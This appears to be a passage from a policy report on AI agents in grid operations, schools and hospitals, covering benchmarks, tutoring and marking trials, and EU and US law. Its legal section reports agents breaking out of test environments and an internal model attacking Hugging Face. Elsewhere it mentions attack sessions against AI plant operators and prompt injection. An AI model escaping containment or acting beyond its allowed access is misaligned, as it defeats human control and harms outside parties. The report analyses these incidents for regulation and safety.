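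Cheaper models, which a utility might choose to keep its data in-house, averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. The program around the model made a large difference. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one program and 0.44 in another. Some errors would be dangerous in practice. One answer gave a short-circuit current a thousand times too small, which could lead an engineer to install a circuit breaker that can't interrupt the real current. Other agents scheduled batteries beyond their limits.

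The problems are small, and agents don't have to use professional grid software, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could do an engineer's job. The checking program was also wrong on one problem, where all three agents in the main test correctly disagreed with it about the location of a fault. Trashchenkov found a mistake in the checker that its own tests had missed because their reference answers came from the same code.

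*GridMind* (2025) describes agents that pass calculations to a conventional solver to avoid wrong numbers from the language model. All the language models tested, large and small, succeeded every time on a test grid with 118 connection points.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule. The agent interprets the request and chooses the tools, trusted software does the calculation, and a separate check tests whether the result respects physical limits. If the check fails, the agent can retry a limited number of times or report that it has no answer. This is the same idea as checking a plan before an agent acts on it, but it is much easier to apply in energy because engineers already have software that models the physics.

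The rule makes a large difference when the solver can find the best answer directly. When Rojas and colleagues tested scheduling for electric car charging, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the required energy undelivered as their agent did. The rule helped less with diagnosing and fixing grid failures, where an agent repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52%. An operator would still have to deal with the other 22 cases, but would know that the agent had not solved them.

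Few of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. But those models would still need the solver and the check, because an operator can't tell a correct voltage from an invented one by reading it.

### Attacks on plants and grids

An agent in a control room would also give attackers something new to manipulate. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues found that 8.7% to 12.1% of attack sessions in a simulated nuclear plant run by AI operators ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

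CISA and its partners expect AI-enabled attacks on both office IT and operational technology to increase. They are particularly concerned about engineering documents such as network diagrams and safety information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A utility that gathers these documents in one place for an agent to read also makes them easier to steal together. The agencies therefore advise utilities to limit what they share with AI models, especially models that another company hosts.

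### What grid bodies have published

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, and operators it certifies are responsible for control-room decisions. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a rush of new research and products as the grid becomes more complex.

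From 2022 to 2024, a working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, considered how AI could help with data overload and the growing mental load on operators. These problems are a good reason to want AI in a control room, but a poorly tuned system could add to the load by raising false alarms.

The International Society of Automation (2025) argues for "bright-line criteria" to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. A clear line would be easier to audit than a general requirement for human oversight, because an inspector can check whether an agent can send commands to a breaker but would find it much harder to establish whether the person approving those commands was paying attention.

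Grid operators sound more enthusiastic. Khan (2026) reports in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that Le Xie, a PJM board member, called for "responsible optimism" at the company's October summit. Xie is also one of the researchers behind the solar-plant test.

The NERC standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record the configuration of important computer systems and control changes to it, but this process may miss some changes to AI tools. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without altering anything in that record. Ampyx is a consultancy with an interest in such gaps, but the problem is real for any agent that runs on a rented model. A utility could partly deal with it by rerunning a fixed set of test cases every week and investigating any change in the answers.

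Regulators have also begun to look at how much utilities depend on AI. Utility Dive reports that an audit in New York warned of a "growing dependency".

### Comparison with automatic controls

Grids have relied on automatic controls for decades. For example, a simple protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker if the current stays above a set value for a set time. An engineer can write this rule down completely, then test the relay before installing it by feeding in currents and measuring how quickly it responds. The case against agents in real-time control is that nobody can write a comparable specification for a system that reads free text and may respond differently to the same request, rather than that machines should never act alone.

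Predictable controls can still cause blackouts. In the example of the two lines, a relay might disconnect the overloaded second line exactly as its designers intended and leave the city without power. But engineers who know the relay's settings can simulate that sequence and reduce the flow before it happens. If an agent were involved, they would have to simulate many of its possible responses and could still miss the one that occurs.

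Some AI systems are easier to test than others. CISA and its partners note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect unusual readings. Such a model may take only a few measurements as input, so engineers can test it across most of the range of inputs it will receive.

In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control systems and cybersecurity. Siemens Energy sells such systems, but the test results support his argument. The solar-plant task suggests a sensible division of work, in which an agent spends several minutes finding better settings, an engineer runs the eight tests and approves the change, and a conventional controller applies the settings within milliseconds. The controller keeps working if the agent goes offline.

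## How are agents tested and supervised in education?

An agent's mistake in a school or university may go unnoticed for months. If a tutoring agent gives too much help, pupils may hand in good homework all year and then do badly in the exam. A student who gets 62 for an essay that deserved 74 may never find out, because she doesn't see what another marker would have given it. An agent that exposes children's records may cause no visible harm until someone misuses them years later.

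Schools deploy some of these agents, and students use others on their own. A school can choose an agent that tutors, marks or handles admissions, and limit its permissions. But a student can tell an agent in her web browser to complete an online course for her. That agent uses her login, and the school has little control over it.

Institutions' own agents are fairly new. On EdTech's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent* reports that Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, has released an agent to its US customers. Government Technology reports that the Illinois Institute of Technology cut its transcript processing time from about a month to a day, but that system dates from 2023 and sounds more like conventional automation. An Oracle executive quoted in the same article says "we are in the earliest days".

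### Trials of AI tutors

The tutors in the main trials were chatbots or similar software. The trials measured whether AI helps people learn, so they are poor evidence of whether an agent could safely change marks or deadlines.

An AI tutor can improve students' work without improving their knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, but worse than other pupils on a later exam without it. A second version of the tutor, with safeguards based on teachers' advice, reduced the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the trial didn't show a gain in unaided learning.

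The largest university trial also had disappointing results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned instructors to teach with or without a GPT-4o tutor that drew on their course materials. Grades fell in the courses with the tutor, and so did participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

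Other trials were more encouraging. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that pupils who revised with an AI tutor called Medly did better in science tests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI scored higher on a test but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, tested an AI tutor under supervision, with a human tutor checking every message before it was sent.

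The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.33 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

| Trial | Students | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school pupils, four maths sessions | Practice without AI | 17% lower on an unaided exam after unrestricted use |
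| Kestin and colleagues | 194 physics undergraduates, two lessons | Active-learning classes | Larger gains on an immediate test |
| *Experimental Evidence* | College students, one session | Studying without AI | About 0.25 SD higher, with a smaller gain a week later |
| Medly | 929 GCSE science pupils, of whom 644 finished | Usual revision | 0.33 SD higher |
| Google and Eedi | 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools | Human tutors | At least as good on every measure |
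| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, one semester | Same or similar courses without the tutor | Final grades 0.27 to 0.37 SD lower |

The positive results come with caveats. In the Medly trial, 33% of the control group dropped out, compared with 28% of the pupils who had the tutor, which could have biased the comparison. In the Google and Eedi trial, human tutors approved 76.4% of the AI tutor's drafts with almost no editing but changed or replaced the rest, so the AI tutor might have done worse unsupervised.

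The negative result at the US university is also hard to interpret. Participation fell by 0.90 SD, so if quizzes and discussions counted toward the final grade, grades could have fallen without students learning any less. GPT-4o is also an old model, though a better one wouldn't necessarily lead students to do the work themselves.

### Agreement with human markers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies of language models that mark essays. The most common measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

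κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the share of essays that got mark i from a person and mark j from the model, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the gap, a disagreement of ten marks counts a hundred times as much as a disagreement of one. The reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Only seven of the studies used essays to test subject knowledge, while 55 used language-learning tasks.

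*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The highest agreement with human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at all three universities, so a university can't rely on another university's test.

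The models' marks bunched in the middle. On average, they undermarked First-class work (70 or above) by 11.9 marks and overmarked work below 50 by 11.6. An essay that deserved 74 would typically get about 62, a full degree class lower. None of the models did better with the full marking criteria or with an instruction to avoid bunching. Averaging the three models' marks didn't solve the problem either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments.

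The models were much better at reproducing their own marks. When they marked 165 assignments five times each, 87% to 99% of the assignments stayed in the same degree class, depending on the model. But consistent marks can still be wrong, just as an agent can fail the same tasks on every run.

Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier studies of comparable work, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge correlated at 0.67 with the human marks, within that range, but at Manchester Metropolitan all three models were below it. Corsi and colleagues used general-purpose models without sample essays, so a system trained on a university's own marking might do better.

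### Unequal marks and appeals

An automatic marker that rewards style may be unfair to some groups of students, such as those who write in a second language. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. The models' combined marks were reliably associated with 20 of them, compared with five for the human marks.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open-weight models gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing. The paper suggests considering automatic marking only for subjects with objective answers, but in its own maths test the models' marks had almost no correlation with human marks.

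England's exams regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) explains that even experts can't easily tell why a language model gave a particular mark, and that tools for explaining models can mislead. A model can write reasons for a mark on request, but those reasons may not be what produced the mark.

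Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, thinks students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a mark. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he also said that the appeals system, which lets students request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. A person who re-marks the work can at least point to the criteria it failed to meet and answer questions about the decision.

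Williamson considers AI more promising as a check on human markers. A university could ask for a second human opinion whenever the model and the marker differ by more than ten marks. But because the models give most essays similar marks, this rule would mostly flag the best and worst essays, even when the human mark was right.

### Agents that complete coursework

Since 2025, students have been able to use agents for more than writing essays. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents can log in to Canvas with a student's password, complete quizzes, join discussions and submit assignments. In *Agentic AI*, a physics instructor describes having an agent act as a test student. The agent "aced" an exam in his modern physics course and submitted a research paper with five real references. *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written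 assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that an MIT committee concluded in August that AI can complete almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments.

In February 2026, the start-up Companion.AI advertised an agent called Einstein that would watch lectures, write papers and submit homework. Futurism questioned whether it worked as advertised. The company soon took its website down, but accounts of why differ. Its founder told Times Higher Education (*Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*) that he had received a legal letter from the firm that licenses Einstein's name, while an article quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) mentions a letter from Instructure. He may have received both. A trademark claim wouldn't stop a similar product under another name.

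IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, describes US students who hand whole online courses to general-purpose agents, so they don't need a special product. It says AI companies have done almost nothing to prevent this. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, argued that making agents identify themselves on learning platforms would put students' privacy and security at risk.

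Agents sometimes refuse such work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested them on online surveys instead of coursework. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 trials of one survey because the consent form asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. Colleges can't rely on refusals, because a student can switch to another agent.

### Why detection is unreliable

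An agent that uses a student's account looks like the student to the learning platform. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) concludes that no platform can reliably detect agents by itself, let alone block them. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* also describes their activity as currently undetectable. Some agents leave traces. In the survey tests, Perplexity's agent pasted its answers into the form. But honest students also paste text, and a developer could easily make an agent type instead.

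Blackboard wants AI companies to attach a cryptographic signature to everything an agent does on a website. This would identify agents from companies that cooperate, but not agents built for cheating.

Brown, who directs Colorado State University's academic integrity programme, considers lockdown browsers the most effective technical solution. They restrict what else a student's computer can do during a quiz, but they don't stop the student from using a second device. According to Blackboard, an institution can prevent access to agents only if it controls the device or the whole network, which is more realistic for a school than for a university.

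Software that detects AI-written text is also unreliable, especially after a student edits the text. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) says that the software's limitations make it a poor basis for serious accusations. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the 900 honest ones. Of the 98 flagged essays, 18 would be honest, so almost one accusation in five would be false. The penalty can be severe. In England, students who don't disclose their use of AI in coursework could lose a whole A level, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reported in October that US universities are turning away from detectors.

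Many institutions are therefore changing assessments. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) announced on 18 November that the regulator would propose changes to coursework in A level history and English, because it is increasingly hard to tell who wrote unsupervised work. Princeton has ended its century-old practice of unsupervised exams. California Virtual Campus warns that a return to in-person exams could exclude disabled students and working adults, and suggests projects and assignments that show how students reached their answers.

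Students and staff who use these agents also put records at risk. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. An instructor's agent might have access to the records of everyone in her class.

### What official standards require

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, which apply to England, are the most detailed of the main official documents. UNESCO published guidance on generative AI in education in 2023, and the US Department of Education sent schools and states a letter about AI in 2025. The OECD's AI principles, revised in 2024, cover all uses of AI.

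| Source | Monitoring | Data | Human decisions | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department for Education | Log prompts and responses, and alert staff to possible harm | Assess privacy risks, and don't train models on pupils' data without a lawful basis | Teachers can override time limits if they record why | Includes chatbots that tutor, but has no separate rules for agents that act |
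| UNESCO | Check tools before adopting them | Protect privacy, with a minimum age of 13 for independent use | People stay accountable for high-stakes decisions | No separate rules |
| OECD | Keep decisions traceable | Respect privacy | People can override a system or shut it down | Broad enough to include agents, but not specific to them |
| US Department of Education | Users should understand how tools work | Follow federal privacy law | Educators lead, with AI in support | No separate rules |

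The English standards address the risk that pupils let AI do their thinking. By default, a product should start with hints and show a full solution only after a pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work for them. A school could use these reports to spot overreliance before the exam.

The standards are less useful for an agent that changes marks or records. The logging rules are for products that pupils use, so they may not apply to an agent that works for staff. They require a record of prompts and responses but don't mention tool calls, so a product could record that a teacher asked it to "update the marks" without recording which marks it changed. A school should also ask for a record of those changes, and require a teacher's approval before an agent changes a mark.

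The UK government also plans to test AI tools in schools. In March, a minister said the EdTech Testbeds programme would measure the tools' effects on workload, learning and inclusion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026).

### Access to tutoring against restraint

The best argument for AI tutors is that most families cannot afford good human tutoring. An AI tutor could help a pupil who revises alone in the evening, when no teacher is available to explain things. The Medly trial is the most relevant evidence for such pupils because it compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision rather than with a human tutor.

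Bauckham argued for restraint in a speech reported in Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), calling "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. Liu and colleagues' results support some of his concern. The estimated losses were larger among students who were the first in their family to attend university, a group that wider access to tutoring is supposed to help.

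Replacing teachers altogether looks much riskier than offering extra practice. New America's *The AI College* (2026) reports policy failures, possible legal violations and widespread frustration among students at Maestro University, a for-profit college that replaced its instructors with a chatbot.

A group of schools could find out fairly cheaply whether an AI tutor helps their pupils by giving it to a randomly chosen half of their classes for a term. They would then test all the pupils without its help, at the end of the term and again a few months later.

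## Which laws apply, and who answers when an agent fails?

If a hospital's agent tells a caller with chest pain to wait for an appointment next week, the hospital, the company that built the agent and the developer of its model may all be held responsible. The European Union has a general AI law, though the law doesn't define an AI agent. The United States has no such federal law, so the rules there depend on the sector and the state.

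### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mainly regulates providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The company that sells the appointment agent is a provider, and the hospital is a deployer.

According to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the Commission has confirmed that the Act fully covers agents, because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that in April the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks of agents.

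The Act regulates an agent partly through the model it runs on. Developers of general-purpose models must give certain documentation to regulators and to the companies that build on their models. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta has not (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

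The Act also regulates agents according to their use. High-risk uses in education include deciding admissions, marking work and watching for cheating in exams. In energy, they include acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. In healthcare, they include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty rather than an exemption, so an operator can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve every action.

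The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software intended only to improve efficiency or convenience has no "safety function", but the definition still includes components whose failure would endanger people or property. A vendor could therefore sell an outage-review agent as a time-saver and still face the high-risk rules if a missed conflict could endanger the public.

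### What applies now

The same amendment delayed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Start | Original date, if changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | |
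| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | |
| High-risk uses, including education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The AI Act therefore doesn't yet require a hospital in the EU to keep an agent's logs or assign someone to oversee it, though other laws may require both. If a provider puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline and doesn't significantly change the design, it can generally keep selling the system afterwards without meeting the new rules. Replacing an agent's model would probably be a significant change, but a provider might argue that it was a routine update.

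### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Once the high-risk rules apply, they will divide the main duties as follows.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
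| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions, and use relevant input data where it controls them |
| Cybersecurity | Make the system resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour | No separate duty, but monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents |

The logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A vendor could arguably comply with a log that omits the text the model received at each step, although investigators find the cause of a failure much more often when they have that text. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough for a school, because a student may not discover a wrong mark until she applies to university.

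The European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe how responsibility for this is divided between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness may achieve little, since a hospital could warn a clerk about automation bias and still ask her to approve 1,000 actions a day.

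The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which could matter for an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. Nobody can yet make a language model fully resistant to prompt injection, so regulators will have to decide how much resistance is enough.

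### One hospital agent under the rules

As long as the appointment agent only books visits, it is probably not high-risk. Its provider must still design it to tell callers that they are talking to AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, unless the use of AI is already obvious.

Suppose the hospital then changes the agent's instructions so that it asks about symptoms and decides which callers need emergency care. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The hospital would have to assess the system, document it and meet the other provider duties in the table. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an organisation that uses a general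 tool such as ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose may also take on these duties.

The original vendor would normally have to give the hospital technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms could leave the hospital with a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. A hospital should check for such a sentence before it expands an agent's tasks.

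If the vendor had originally sold the agent for emergency triage, it would be the provider. It would need a written agreement with the model's developer about the information and access it requires. The hospital would be the deployer, and most hospitals that provide public services would have to assess the agent's effects on people's rights before first using it.

If the agent then told the caller with chest pain to wait and he was seriously harmed, the hospital would have to inform the vendor immediately and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

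### Where open-ended behaviour fits badly

These rules depend on someone deciding what a system is for, but an agent can take on a new task during a call. A caller might mention chest pain while rescheduling a knee appointment, and the agent might reassure him, though neither the vendor nor the hospital intended it to give medical advice. The vendor could say this was outside the agent's purpose, and the hospital could reply that the vendor should have planned for it because patients obviously mention symptoms when they call a hospital. The oversight rule supports the hospital because it covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

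The Act also treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider's initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. This test is easier to apply to a new version of a scanner than to an agent that finds new tools while it runs, or whose model a supplier updates without telling anyone.

The required stop button has a similar problem, because it must halt the system "in a safe state". While stopping a booking agent halfway through a call only annoys the caller, stopping a grid agent halfway through a series of switching operations could leave the grid in a more dangerous state than it was in before the series began or would have been in once it finished.

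*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of agents also have duties under EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Act's first serious test involves the agents that broke out of test environments during the summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breakouts. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

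The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that it could do so in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

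The companies' best defence may be an exemption for "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

The companies can argue that they never planned a real-world test. OpenAI can add that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the company had not put it on the market. The Commission can reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks from development as well as from use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

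The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, since there is little reason to protect research that involves breaking into another company. The companies may have the stronger argument on the wording, at least for models they never released. Some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU should change the law to cover models that are still in testing.

### Existing US rules and three proposals

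In the United States, existing sector rules apply to agents. The FDA regulates those that count as medical devices. Grid operators must meet NERC's reliability standards whether or not they use AI. Federal privacy laws still cover patients' and students' records when an agent reads them.

State laws add duties. Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI has written a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The law exempts appointment scheduling, so the knee patient's agent would have to identify itself in the EU but not under this California law.

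On 4 December, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Backing | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
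| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals focus on the developers of frontier models, so they would probably do little about a hospital that gives its agent too much access. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would matter more to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which might otherwise have to prove that the developer had been careless. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

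### Agent standards

In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may access.

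NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They could still influence a lawsuit, because a court may compare what a hospital did with accepted practice. For example, a hospital that shared one password among several agents would find it harder to defend itself once a recognised standard called for each agent to have its own identity.

### Who pays for the harm

If the caller with chest pain had a heart attack while he waited, he could try to sue the hospital, the company that built the agent, the model's developer and any nurse or doctor supervising the agent. Courts have decided few comparable cases, and most of those involve chatbots.

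The clearest decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a deployer. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But the reasoning would apply easily to a hospital whose agent gives a patient false information.

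US courts have gone less far with the companies that build AI products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, including one against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. Courts have therefore not yet tested the idea that a model's developer is liable as a component maker when someone else's agent causes harm.

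*Mobley v. Workday* offers another way to hold a builder liable. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which supplied hiring software, could be liable for discrimination because it had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. This early ruling decided only whether the case could continue. A patient might try a similar argument against a vendor whose software decides which callers see a nurse.

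The liability of professionals who supervise agents is also largely untested. A doctor who approves a dangerous prescription may be liable for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error. It is less clear what a court would expect of a nurse who had 30 seconds to check each of an agent's proposals. Naming her as the supervisor may not shift the blame from the hospital to her, because she could argue that it gave her an impossible job, and a US hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence anyway.

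A vendor may cap by contract what it owes the hospital, but that doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor.

The EU is making it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a model's developer. A claim that the hospital supervised its agent badly would still depend on national law.

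Under a California law in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this allegation.

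California can cite the disabled safeguards and the earlier message boards, while OpenAI can cite its attempt at isolation and the fact that the software flaw was previously unknown. The state will probably argue that a developer testing its agents' hacking skills should expect them to look for such flaws.

If the state wins, developers would have a stronger reason to contain their tests and monitor them. The ruling would help hospital patients less, because it would concern a developer's test of an internal model rather than a commercial agent that a hospital had chosen and configured.
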